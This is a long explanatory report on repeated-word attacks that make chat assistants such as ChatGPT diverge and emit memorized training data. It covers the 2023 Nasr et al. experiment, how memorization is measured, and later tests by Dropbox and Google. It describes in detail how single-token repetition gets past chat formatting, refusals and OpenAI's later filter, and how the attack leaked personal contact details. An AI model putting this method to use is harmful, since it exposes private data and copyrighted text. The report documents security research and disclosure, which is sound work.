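# Repeated-word attacks that make chat assistants emit memorized training data

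## How chat assistants are made, and what it means for a model to memorize text

A repeated-word attack is a prompt that asks a chat assistant to write one word over and over, or that itself contains the word many times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, would repeat the word a few hundred times and then write unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. An assistant should neither drift into unrelated text nor copy its training data. This section explains why both were surprising by describing how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant and what researchers count as memorized text.

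### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a chat assistant's reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

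Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer takes a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) to reduce a penalty called the loss. A document's loss is the sum of −log p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A token adds 0 to the loss if p is 1 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Beam, a model the company Reflection introduced in late 2026, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

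The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and so may not do what the user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which GPT-3, the company's base model from 2020, received a request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could easily appear in a list of similar lines on a web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, began its completion with "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from carrying out the task a user has in mind.

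The further training is called post-training, though many papers call it alignment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training but on examples of good responses. People then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

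Training pipelines have grown since then. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open family of models trained through pretraining, "midtraining" on more selective data, and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Beam's reinforcement learning alone ran for four weeks and produced over 100 million practice attempts at tasks. Post-training can now be a large operation in its own right, which is relevant when reading results from 2023.

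Post-training gives the model an assistant persona, the helpful character it presents by default. It also trains the model to refuse some kinds of requests.

The persona works together with a chat template, which users normally never see. The template consists of fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking, and software wraps each message in it before the message reaches the model. In the simple version that Nasr and colleagues print, a system line describes the model as a helpful assistant, the user's words follow under a user label, and the text ends with a label for the assistant. The model still predicts what comes next, which in a text of this shape is a reply. Developers add the template's special tokens during post-training, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out, so pretraining gives those tokens no meaning.

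### Where one document ends and the next begins

The way developers pack documents together for pretraining matters a good deal for the repeated-word attack. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, 2,048 tokens in the case of GPT-3, and many documents are shorter than that. To avoid wasting the space, developers put several documents into one sequence, with an end-of-text token between them. A bread recipe may come just before a court judgment, and OpenAI did not hide the recipe from GPT-3 while it was predicting the judgment. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the end-of-text token gave the model the information it needed to infer that the earlier text was unrelated.

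The model has to learn that inference through the training loss. Suppose the next text to predict is the first line of the court judgment. The recipe is still in the context but doesn't help, and predicting words like "flour" and "yeast" will raise the loss. After many such boundaries, training has pushed the model towards disregarding whatever came before the end-of-text token and predicting the way documents in general begin. Nasr and colleagues describe this as learning to "reset". They add that if a user could insert the token directly, the model might ignore its prompt and start writing as if beginning a new document. OpenAI does not let users insert it.

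Many models also have a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a new text. Nasr and colleagues treat the one in LLaMA, Meta's family of downloadable models, as the counterpart of OpenAI's end-of-text token. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, performs substantially worse when the beginning-of-sequence token is missing.

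Some developers no longer rely on the model to learn the reset. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the older arrangement, a continuous stream of text with only end-of-text tokens between documents, and calls it close to the standard setup for GPT-style models. Reflection also put a separator between documents when it trained Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from crossing document boundaries, and left the first token of each new document out of the loss. A model trained this way has no access to the previous document, so training doesn't teach it to ignore that document. Explanations that rely on a learned reset therefore best fit models like GPT-3. ChatGPT in 2023 was probably one of them, but this is a guess, because no publication describes how OpenAI made that model.

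### What counts as memorized

"Memorization" is a technical term that Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, call unfortunate because it sounds like a person studying for an exam. A model's weights hold statistical relationships, not text stored the way a database stores it. For some passages, those relationships are strong enough that the model can generate the passage again. Extraction happens when such a passage appears in the output, where an outsider can observe it.

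Pretraining should be expected to produce some memorization. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note that the "optimal" way to minimize the loss is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. They also argue that a model can memorize a small number of passages exactly without changing its average loss much. Before their work, the usual view was that large models memorized very little because they showed little overfitting, meaning that they didn't predict their training data much better than new text. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a training loss only about 10% lower than its loss on text it had not seen.

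To show this, the researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, each 256 tokens long. For one third they gave the model only a start token, for another third they added randomness to the opening tokens, and for the rest they supplied five to ten tokens of web text as a prompt. It was harder to tell which samples were memorized. The probability GPT-2 gave a sample was a poor guide, mainly because language models give wrongly high probabilities to a phrase repeated over and over. So the researchers compared GPT-2's probabilities with other measures, such as how much a standard compression program could shrink the text. They suspected that a sample was memorized if GPT-2 predicted it easily but the program could shrink it only a little.

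The researchers picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, searched the web for each one by hand, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the real training data. They found 604 memorized passages. Most were ordinary material such as news headlines, log files and software licences, but 16 contained contact details of private individuals. Samples generated from only a start token produced 191 of the 604, so a model sometimes reproduces memorized text even without an instruction to follow.

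Nasr and colleagues later separated two things that a study of this kind might be measuring:

- A piece of training text is *extractably memorized* if an adversary without access to the training set can construct some prompt that makes the model produce that text exactly. In symbols, Gen(p) = x, where p is the prompt, x is the training text and Gen is the model's procedure for generating text. The prompt can be anything at all.
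- A piece of training text is *discoverably memorized* if the model produces it when given the words that really come before it in the training set. The condition is again Gen(p) = x, but now p followed by x must itself be a passage in the training data.

The second test requires knowing at least part of the training data. The first test is closer to what an attacker could do. Read literally, though, the first test is too broad, because a model that repeats sentences on request can "produce" any sentence. Carlini and colleagues had already noticed this problem in their GPT-2 work, and they avoided it by keeping their prompts short. Denying the adversary access to the training set also helps, although much of the training text is on the public web.

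*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured discoverable memorization. In an invented example from the paper, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number counts as memorized if it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is". In the real tests, the model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. By this measure, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training set.

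A model might complete a passage correctly by guessing well, without having memorized it. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. On a test sample that deliberately over-represented duplicated text, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. Guessing therefore explains at most a small part of the result.

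The same study found that memorization rises with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Prompt length is the most relevant to what happened with ChatGPT. On the duplicate-heavy sample, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The model was the same in both tests, so failing to produce a passage from one prompt is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized it.

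Before 2023, figures for how much training data models could reproduce differed by a factor of at least 100,000. Many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given the true beginnings of passages. Actual extraction had produced about 600 passages from GPT-2, which Nasr and colleagues put at 0.00001% of its training set. (The 2022 study gives an even smaller figure.) One possible explanation was that an outsider's prompts work far worse than true beginnings. The other was that models were already emitting plenty of training text, but nobody could confirm it because four people with a search engine could check only a limited amount of output. Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right for open models, whose training data can be searched.

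Nasr and colleagues also found that discoverable and extractable memorization overlap only partly. In GPT-J, 5,010 passages were discoverably memorized, and prompting with random web snippets extracted 1,799 of them. It also extracted 618 passages that the model did not reproduce when given their true beginnings. They call discoverable memorization an upper bound on what an attacker can extract, but because of those 618 passages, it is better treated as a good estimate.

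### Why a chat interface seemed to close off extraction

The methods that extracted memorized text from base models ran into two obstacles with chat assistants. The first is the chat template. If a user gives a base model the first half of a passage, the model continues it. In a chat, the template marks the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's turn, so the model always begins a new reply instead of continuing the user's text. The user can ask for a continuation, but the model treats that as a request to respond to.

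The second obstacle is that the assistant may refuse or evade the request. Nasr and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of GPT-4, which mentions training the model to refuse certain requests, including ones related to extracting training data. In their own example of an evasion, they gave ChatGPT the opening of a passage about the BBC that stopped just before the number of staff, and asked it to write out those words and continue from there. ChatGPT apologized, said the user had not given complete information about the staff numbers, and began to talk about the BBC as of its last update.

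ChatGPT had memorized that passage, but a tester relying on this exchange would have recorded that it had not. Both obstacles work equally well whether or not the text is still in the weights.

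## The 2023 experiment on ChatGPT

Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, discovered the repeated-word attack by accident. On 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for an unrelated paper, he noticed that ChatGPT behaved very strangely when a prompt contained something like "and then say poem poem poem". He and his colleagues didn't know what they had found, but their first analysis, on 31 July, showed that long stretches of the output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of text that developers had used to train several open models. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, waited the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix, and published on 28 November.

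Nasr and colleagues mention several independent researchers who came across the same behaviour in early August and, like the team itself in July, didn't realize that the model was reproducing training data. The copying is easy to miss because a page of book reviews and giveaway notices looks like the output of a broken chatbot, and nobody can tell that part of it is copied without something to compare it with.

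### The baseline test

The experiment used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI also sold to developers through an API. Before trying repetition at scale, the researchers measured how much training text an ordinary attack would extract. They had prompted base models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. ChatGPT would have replied to these snippets instead of continuing them, so the researchers asked it to write out some random tokens and then keep going. In the example they print, the model copied the tokens correctly and then wrote "Hello! How can I assist you today?"

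Several thousand prompts of this kind produced 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of those tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared word for word in a large collection of web text. That is about 10,000 tokens, or at most 200 passages. The smallest model in the comparison, Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter base model OPT, had a rate of 0.031%. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model related to the chat model that follows instructions but has no conversational format.

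The low figure might have meant that ChatGPT had memorized very little, or that it had memorized a lot that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue against the first explanation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a revised and extended account of the same work. Larger models memorize more, so to have memorized so little, ChatGPT would probably have had to be smaller than the open models in the comparison, which is hard to believe given how well it performed.

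### What happened under repetition

In the 2025 version, the prompt asks ChatGPT to repeat "poem" forever and also contains the word 50 times. ChatGPT wrote it several hundred times before turning to other text. The researchers call a response divergent if the model first does the repetitive task correctly and then writes something else, so refusals and replies that simply stop don't count. The word "forever" made little difference. A prompt consisting only of one repeated token also caused divergence, often after fewer than 200 repeats.

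When the repeated word was a single token, ChatGPT diverged almost every time, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation by a member of the team. Most of what ChatGPT wrote after diverging was nonsense, and only a small part matched existing text.

The paper includes a full transcript of one run that used the word "book". After the repetitions, the output continues for pages in the style of a blog about young-adult fiction, with reviews, star ratings, author biographies and the dates of promotional tours. Some of it is incoherent, such as a plot summary in which the heroine is torn between a man called Fowler and "a soldier named Fowler". But it also contains several-line biographies of real authors, with lists of their titles, that match existing web text exactly.

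The researchers shaded this transcript by the length of each match with existing text. The words "I mean, it was dark, but" also have a match, but this wouldn't count as copying because people write such phrases all the time. The researchers therefore needed a rule for how long a match must be before coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation, and a way to apply it to millions of tokens.

### How the researchers checked for copying

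OpenAI has never published ChatGPT's training data, so the team built a substitute. They merged four public collections that other developers had assembled for pretraining: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). After they removed duplicate documents, they had about 9 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. OpenAI presumably also trained on a lot of web text, so the substitute should overlap heavily with ChatGPT's training data.

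The researchers used an index called a suffix array because searching 9 terabytes from start to finish for every candidate passage would take far too long. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. A suffix array lists a text's suffixes in alphabetical order, so the list for "banana" is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Any string that occurs in a text must be the beginning of one of its suffixes, so "nan" occurs in "banana" because "nana" begins with it. To look for "nan", a program goes to the middle of the list, works out whether "nan" would come earlier or later, discards the other half, and repeats this on the half that remains.

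Each step of the search halves the number of remaining entries, so searching a list of 9 trillion takes only about 43 steps. But the index required 45 terabytes of storage, five times the size of the text itself. The team had to split it into 32 parts and load them into memory one at a time. The whole evaluation took three weeks on a single large machine.

To set a minimum length for a match, the researchers took news articles written after the newest text in the comparison data. Any overlap between those articles and the older text had to be a coincidence or a quotation. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this and counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They also required the passage to be reasonably varied, which excluded long runs of blank space or lists of numbers. Other thresholds changed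 the totals but not the overall trends, including which models memorized more.

The test is strict, but it suits some kinds of text better than others. News prose is a good guide to how often ordinary sentences match by chance, but a worse guide to formulaic text. For instance, the recovered text includes alphabetical lists of countries, which a model that knows the countries and the alphabet could produce without having memorized any particular page. The researchers also recovered an exact bitcoin address and working web addresses that contained random strings of characters. A model could not guess these from general knowledge, so they are very strong evidence of memorization.

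### How anyone knows the text is training data

Many readers doubted the result when it came out. Most of their objections appear in the comments on *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT To Reveal Its Training Data*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot about a report by the outlet 404 Media. One commenter wrote that the researchers only "presumed" the text was training material and couldn't prove it. Another suggested that ChatGPT might have pulled the text from a live web page because of a bug. A third looked up the contact details in the best-known example and reported that the e-mail address no longer worked.

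The 50-token rule guards against coincidental matches. Readers could also check some of the matches without the 9-terabyte collection. A reply on Slashdot quotes 404 Media's reporter, who had searched for the published passages and found them on news sites, fan wikis and terms-of-service pages, among other places. The dead e-mail address proves little either way, because the researchers counted a contact detail as real if it appeared in their text collection, and old web pages contain many addresses that have stopped working.

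Live retrieval is harder to exclude, because a page that was in the collection may still be online, and an exact match could then come from either memorization or software that had just fetched the page. But the researchers used the model through the developer interface, and ChatGPT did not search the web by default at that time, as another commenter pointed out. The form of the output also fits memorization better. In several cases the model ran two memorized texts together, such as two different software licences, and in the transcript invented reviews lead straight into copied biographies. Software that fetched pages would be unlikely to blend them. When Nasr and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the beginnings of the longest extracted passages, it could also complete most of them. The simplest explanation is that both models had learned the passages during pretraining.

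The commenter who objected to "presumed" was right only that nobody outside OpenAI can check the training set for the text. The matching method shows that the text existed on the web and is very unlikely to have appeared in the output by chance. Those two facts support a strong inference that the text came from the training data, and no commenter offered another explanation that fits as well.

### What came out

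The team extracted over 10,000 unique passages with $200 worth of queries; the 2025 version gives 27,171 for the same amount. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. Much of the material was copyright notices, fragments of JavaScript, legal disclaimers, and bibliographies. The team also extracted paragraphs from novels, the complete abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and whole poems, including "The Raven".

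The repeated word had some influence on what the model wrote after it stopped repeating. The novels and poems appeared when the prompt used "book" or "poem", and explicit material was more common when the repeated word was explicit. Any explanation that treats divergence as a fresh start has to account for this influence.

The researchers checked 15,000 generations (complete responses) for personal information. They searched for details such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and used a language model to find anything the searches missed. They then looked up each candidate in the text collection to separate real details from invented ones. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the generations. Of the generations that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details.

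The 16.9% figure is a share of responses, and one response can contain thousands of tokens, so the share of copied text could be much smaller. The category was also broad and included web addresses and social media handles. A narrower automatic count in the 2025 version found phone numbers or e-mail addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 generations, or 9.5%. The researchers report that dozens of individuals were affected, far fewer than the number of responses.

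All these counts are lower bounds, because the method can only find passages that are in the 9-terabyte collection. To see how much it missed, the team manually searched Google for the contents of 494 outputs. They found 150 that appeared on the web, while the automatic method had found 70. The comparison slightly favors the manual search, which accepted nearly exact matches while the software did not, but the automatic method probably still missed a good deal.

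The size of the collection also made a large difference. The researchers would have found slightly under 20% of the passages if they had used a random 200 gigabytes of it instead of all 9 terabytes. They estimated that doubling the collection would turn up perhaps another 20%. Its contents mattered too. The 400-gigabyte Pile accounted for more of the matches than RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's training data resembled The Pile more closely.

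### Words of one token and words of several

The attack worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. When asked to repeat a word made of several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. It never switched from repeating the word to producing other text, so it never emitted training data this way. Cooper describes prompts with two or three tokens as "more variable" in causing divergence, but the original paper says "never" and gives a fuller account of the experiment.

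When a prompt asks the model to repeat a word forever, a one-token word such as "poem" produces a sequence of identical tokens, while a two-token word produces a sequence that alternates between two tokens.

OpenAI did not publish the probabilities that gpt-3.5-turbo assigned to its tokens, but it did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers tested 40 words on that model and measured how likely it was to repeat each word once more after a given number of repetitions. For one-token words, this probability fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after about 250 repetitions, while for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a general limit on reply length or something like boredom with repetition. The failure seems to depend on an unbroken run of one token. The researchers could not explain why, but they suspected that such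 a run has an effect like that of the end-of-text token.

Even among one-token words, the results varied enormously, with "company" making ChatGPT emit training data 164 times as often as "know" did. Some words caused divergence less often, and others caused it but led to less copying afterwards. The exact ratio means little because it compares the best word on a long list with one that produced almost nothing. Still, someone who had tried the attack with only "know", "thing" or "to" would have had good reason to think it didn't work.

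### The 150-fold and threefold figures

Two ratios from the experiment became well known. Nasr and colleagues reported that the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as earlier attacks did, and three times as often as "the base model". Earlier attacks had a rate of 0.02%, so the first ratio implies a rate of 3%. The 2025 version of the paper gives figures that imply a close result, 2.9%. In a further experiment, the team retrained the chat model on examples of plain text completion and got a rate of 16.9%, which was 5.9 times the rate under the repeated-word attack.

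| Model | Post-training | Prompt | Share of output tokens in copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | No | Wikipedia snippet | 0.031% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | No | Wikipedia snippet | 0.789% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Yes | Wikipedia snippet | 0.85% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Yes | Random tokens, then "continue" | 0.02% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Yes | Repeated word | about 3% |

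Roughly 3% of ChatGPT's output under the attack was copied text. Cooper at one point describes the figure as nearly 3% of ChatGPT's training data, a much larger claim that the experiment doesn't support. The figure depends on which words the attacker chooses, and in the strongest configuration over 5% of the output was copied.

The 150-fold ratio is large mainly because the baseline was so low. It shows how much memorized data the ordinary attack missed, but not whether 3% is a lot. The threefold comparison is more useful for that, since 3% divided by 0.85% is about 3.5.

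This comparison has problems too. The "base model" was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. The 2023 paper calls it "still aligned" in one place, while the 2025 version describes it as not aligned. Outsiders never had access to the real base model. The researchers also prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with snippets of Wikipedia but ChatGPT with repeated words, so the ratio reflects differences in both the models and the attacks.

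The ratio may also be too high. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues report a smaller test in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and 2.48% of its tokens were in copied passages. ChatGPT's rate under the attack is only about 1.2 times that figure. The earlier figure of 0.85% rests on far more text and may well be the better estimate, but a rate that differs by a factor of three between two tests of the same model is a weak basis for a threefold ratio. The safer conclusion is that repetition raised ChatGPT's copying from almost nothing to at least the level of a similar model without the chat format.

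### How much ChatGPT had memorized in total

Over 93% of the extracted passages appeared only once in all the output, 4% appeared twice, and 0.05% appeared ten times or more. This suggests that the team had extracted only a small fraction of the passages the model had memorized. If a model had memorized only a few thousand passages, the same ones would soon appear repeatedly.

The Good–Turing estimator, a standard statistical method, uses such counts to estimate the chance that the next passage will be new. In its simplest form, the estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of passages seen so far, counting repeats, and N₁ is the number that have appeared exactly once. The published frequencies give a chance of roughly four in five. By simulating many further draws, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT could be made to emit at least 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences.

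The researchers did not trust their first estimate. When they tried the same method on GPT-J, the estimate was too low until they had about 500 million extracted examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many for ChatGPT. So they made a second estimate by assuming that ChatGPT's output would follow roughly the same curve as GPT-J's. This gave hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

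The team extracted a few megabytes of training data from ChatGPT. The gigabyte figure repeated in press reports is an extrapolation based on the behaviour of a different model with different training data, and nobody has extracted that much from ChatGPT. The direct evidence shows only that, after $200 of queries, the rate at which new passages appeared had hardly begun to fall.

### How far the result reached in 2023

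Extraction of training data was not unique to ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which describes experiments from August and September 2025, concludes that extraction of copyrighted training text remains a risk for commercial models despite their safeguards. When they published, however, Nasr and colleagues believed that the repeated-word attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, because it had not worked on any other production model they had tried, including GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger chat model at the time.

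## Reports and repeat tests on other deployed models

Evidence that GPT-4 was vulnerable too appeared within six weeks of the paper's publication. The evidence on deployed models other than gpt-3.5-turbo ranges from transcripts that users posted online to a test in which Google prompted its own models 3,750 times. The posts are weak evidence, but they show how varied the text after divergence can be.

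### What users and engineers saw

A Reddit user asked ChatGPT to respond with only the letter A, as many times as it could. According to BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain*, ChatGPT repeated the letter for a while and then produced what looked like the website of a French bulldog breeder, including a health guarantee and an invitation to e-mail for the price. Futurism tried other letters. D produced musical chords and lyrics, then a jumble of song recommendations and religious references. But when BGR's writer tried Z, A, H and P, ChatGPT just kept repeating the letter.

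BGR suggested that OpenAI might already have fixed the problem, but a handful of attempts could also fail by chance. The model picks its tokens partly at random, and in the 2023 experiment some words worked over a hundred times better than others.

User reports also differ on which models are affected. One user on the blog jazzsequence reports the behaviour in GPT-4 but not in GPT-3.5 or Google's Gemini. flyingpenguin's *Keyword Attacks Break ChatGPT* describes incoherent and often offensive or religious text from GPT-3.5 Turbo after requests to repeat certain words 100 times. The jazzsequence tests also found that letters separated by spaces triggered the glitch, while an unbroken string of the same letter did not. The two inputs look similar to a person but are split into different tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that tokenization matters.

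We can't estimate how often divergence happens from posts like these, because people share the strange results and not the many times when nothing happened. The posts also rarely include the exact model version and settings, and they are especially weak evidence of whether the text is training data. flyingpenguin presents the output as a leak of the conspiracy theories that ChatGPT learned from, but doesn't match any of it to an existing page, and a model trained on a lot of conspiracy theories can also write a new one.

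Two of the posts include guesses about the cause that are probably wrong, at least for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. BGR cites a Reddit user who thought ChatGPT might have instructions to avoid repetition, and flyingpenguin suspected a mechanism for breaking the model out of loops. Either one should also affect words made of several tokens, but Nasr and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stayed almost certain to keep repeating those words.

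The most careful early record comes from Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how the company's security engineers noticed in April 2023, three months before Nasr did, that long runs of repeated characters could make a model ignore its instructions and invent things. By October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test, they put the word "dog" 16,000 times between a question about the name of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a question about the meaning of life. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and repeated "It is to be a good person" until it ran out of space.

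In another test, the engineers repeated a word 3,500 times and then asked GPT-3.5 what context the prompt had provided. The model invented a text about dog health, in explicit anatomical terms. In both cases, the question after the repetitions still seems to have shaped the reply, while the film question before them had no visible effect. We would expect this if a long run of one token works like the boundary between two documents, but two examples are weak evidence.

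Dropbox first took these replies for hallucinations, or content that a model makes up. Its engineers connected them with divergence and training data only after Nasr and colleagues published their work.

### What kind of text follows

Knowing that a model diverged tells you only that it stopped repeating. The text that follows can be of several kinds:

- **Nonsense.** The output doesn't hold together from one phrase to the next, as in Futurism's mixture of chords, songs and religion. Much of what ChatGPT wrote in the 2023 experiment was like this.
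- **Fluent prose that resembles a web page.** The invented book reviews in the 2023 transcript are an example. They have the form of real reviews, but no match in existing text.
- **Copied text.** The output matches a passage in the training data, or in a good substitute for it, at a length that rules out coincidence.
- **Text in another voice.** The model writes as some character, which may or may not resemble the assistant.

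The bulldog advertisement could be either copied text or a fluent imitation. Many breeders use similar phrases about vet checks and up-to-date shots, so finding each phrase online would not show that the model copied the advertisement. *Retracing the Past* (2025), which sorts an open model's responses to repetition prompts into three categories, also counts a response as memorized only if it exactly matches training data.

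The fourth kind overlaps with the others, since a copied interview is also in somebody's voice, but it is listed separately because some of the text sounds like an assistant. One GPT-4 reply on jazzsequence starts mid-sentence with stray punctuation, explains that the user is "effectively asking the program to continue the previous text", and ends by asking for more details. The GPT-3.5 reply about the meaning of life in Dropbox's example directly answered a user's question, although the model then got stuck on it.

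The Daily Dot describes a similar case from 2025, when people posted videos of ChatGPT trying to read long rows of repeated characters aloud. In one video, ChatGPT responded to a request for the letter R with a sound like a demon bellowing, then offered to repeat the exercise with another letter. The cause may differ from that of divergence in text, since this was speech, but the example shows that the assistant persona can return after strange output.

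If a model sometimes diverged into the voice of an AI character, this would count against the simplest explanation of divergence, which is that the model loses its post-training and goes back to writing ordinary web pages. It would not mean that what the character said about the model was true. The model could have learned the voice from fiction about talking computers, which is common on the web, or from post-training, which adds many examples of an AI writing in the first person. Researchers couldn't tell which from a single transcript, but they could give the same prompts to the base model and count how often the voice appears.

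### OpenAI's filter and the December 2023 warnings

Press accounts conflict on when OpenAI responded. The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023, which Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* mistakenly gives as the date of the patch. Dropbox's tests with "dog" and other words date from 26 October, so OpenAI was still accepting very repetitive prompts eight weeks later.

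Journalists who tried the attack after publication got different results. 404 Media's reporter asked ChatGPT to repeat "poem", but the attack failed, and the summary of the request read "Repeating 'poem' request denied". When Engadget asked it to repeat "reply", ChatGPT did so and eventually produced a name and a Skype ID. Engadget doesn't mention checking whether these belonged to a real person, so its test is stronger evidence of continued divergence than of continued data leakage.

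In early December, users began to see warnings when they made such requests. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging the requests under its terms of service and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* described the same kind of warning in its own test, and noted that the terms prohibited "automated or programmatic" extraction of data but did not mention asking for repeated words. The warning stated only that the content "may violate" the rules, which is less definite than 404 Media's headline. According to Candid.Technology, the warning appeared often with GPT-4 but only sometimes with GPT-3.5.

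Some users got a refusal from the model instead of a warning. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* describes a test by Business Insider in which ChatGPT's reply was that repeating words could seem "spammy or unhelpful" and would have no real value to users. This reply is not good evidence of why OpenAI made the change, because a chat model can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal. OpenAI did not respond to questions from Engadget or 404 Media.

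The warnings and the refusals probably had different causes. A fixed error message suggests that separate software checks the conversation, while a refusal in the model's own words could come from post-training or from instructions that OpenAI added to the prompt. Software that blocks a prompt doesn't change the model or remove the data it has memorized.

### Dropbox's tests after the filter

By 4 January 2024, OpenAI's developer interface was blocking prompts that repeated one token often enough. Breitenbach and Wood call this the first protection against repeated tokens they had seen from OpenAI. They found that it didn't block every kind of repetitive prompt, and that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would still diverge and emit what appeared to be memorized text.

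GPT-3.5 wrote text from the documentation of jq, a program for processing data. Four sentences closely matched the public web page, with overlaps of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. Each overlap is below the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues used, although they total 112 tokens. The model very likely learned these sentences from the page or a copy of it. The repeated string contained the program's name, so the repetition influenced the text that followed, as it had with "book" and "poem".

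GPT-4 wrote twelve verses of the Book of Genesis in wording very close, but not identical, to the 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. It didn't produce the passage every time, and in another run it added verses from 2 Samuel and Esther.

A memorized Bible passage is unsurprising, because the web contains many copies. But when Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 directly for one of the verses in every version it knew, it did not produce the wording that the repetitive prompt elicited.

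These results were only a few examples, and Dropbox did not measure how often they occurred. They are still stronger evidence than the user reports, because the engineers recorded the models, dates and prompts and compared the output with a source. The engineers also report that OpenAI confirmed both findings as vulnerabilities that allowed extraction of training data. This confirmation is stronger evidence than a match with a public page, because OpenAI knows what it trained on. The failed attempts on GPT-4 in 2023 therefore showed only that those particular prompts did not work.

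Some of Dropbox's examples also conflict with the finding that divergence requires a one-token word. However, those examples had the repetition in the prompt, while the finding came from asking ChatGPT to produce the repetition, and the two methods may not have quite the same effect. When Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it wrote more than 10,700 tokens of correct repetition in under ten minutes.

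Dropbox formally reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January. By 29 January, OpenAI had extended its filter to the prompts in the report, and it added a time limit for very long requests. Breitenbach and Wood published their account on 19 March. They wrote that the attack also works on other companies' models and on open ones, but left the details for a later post.

### Google's tests on Gemini

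*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, describes the largest published test on a deployed model since 2023. Google repeated a test it had used on Gemini 1.5, prompting the model 3,750 times, 30 times for each of 125 single-token characters. It then identified the responses that had diverged and checked those against the training data.

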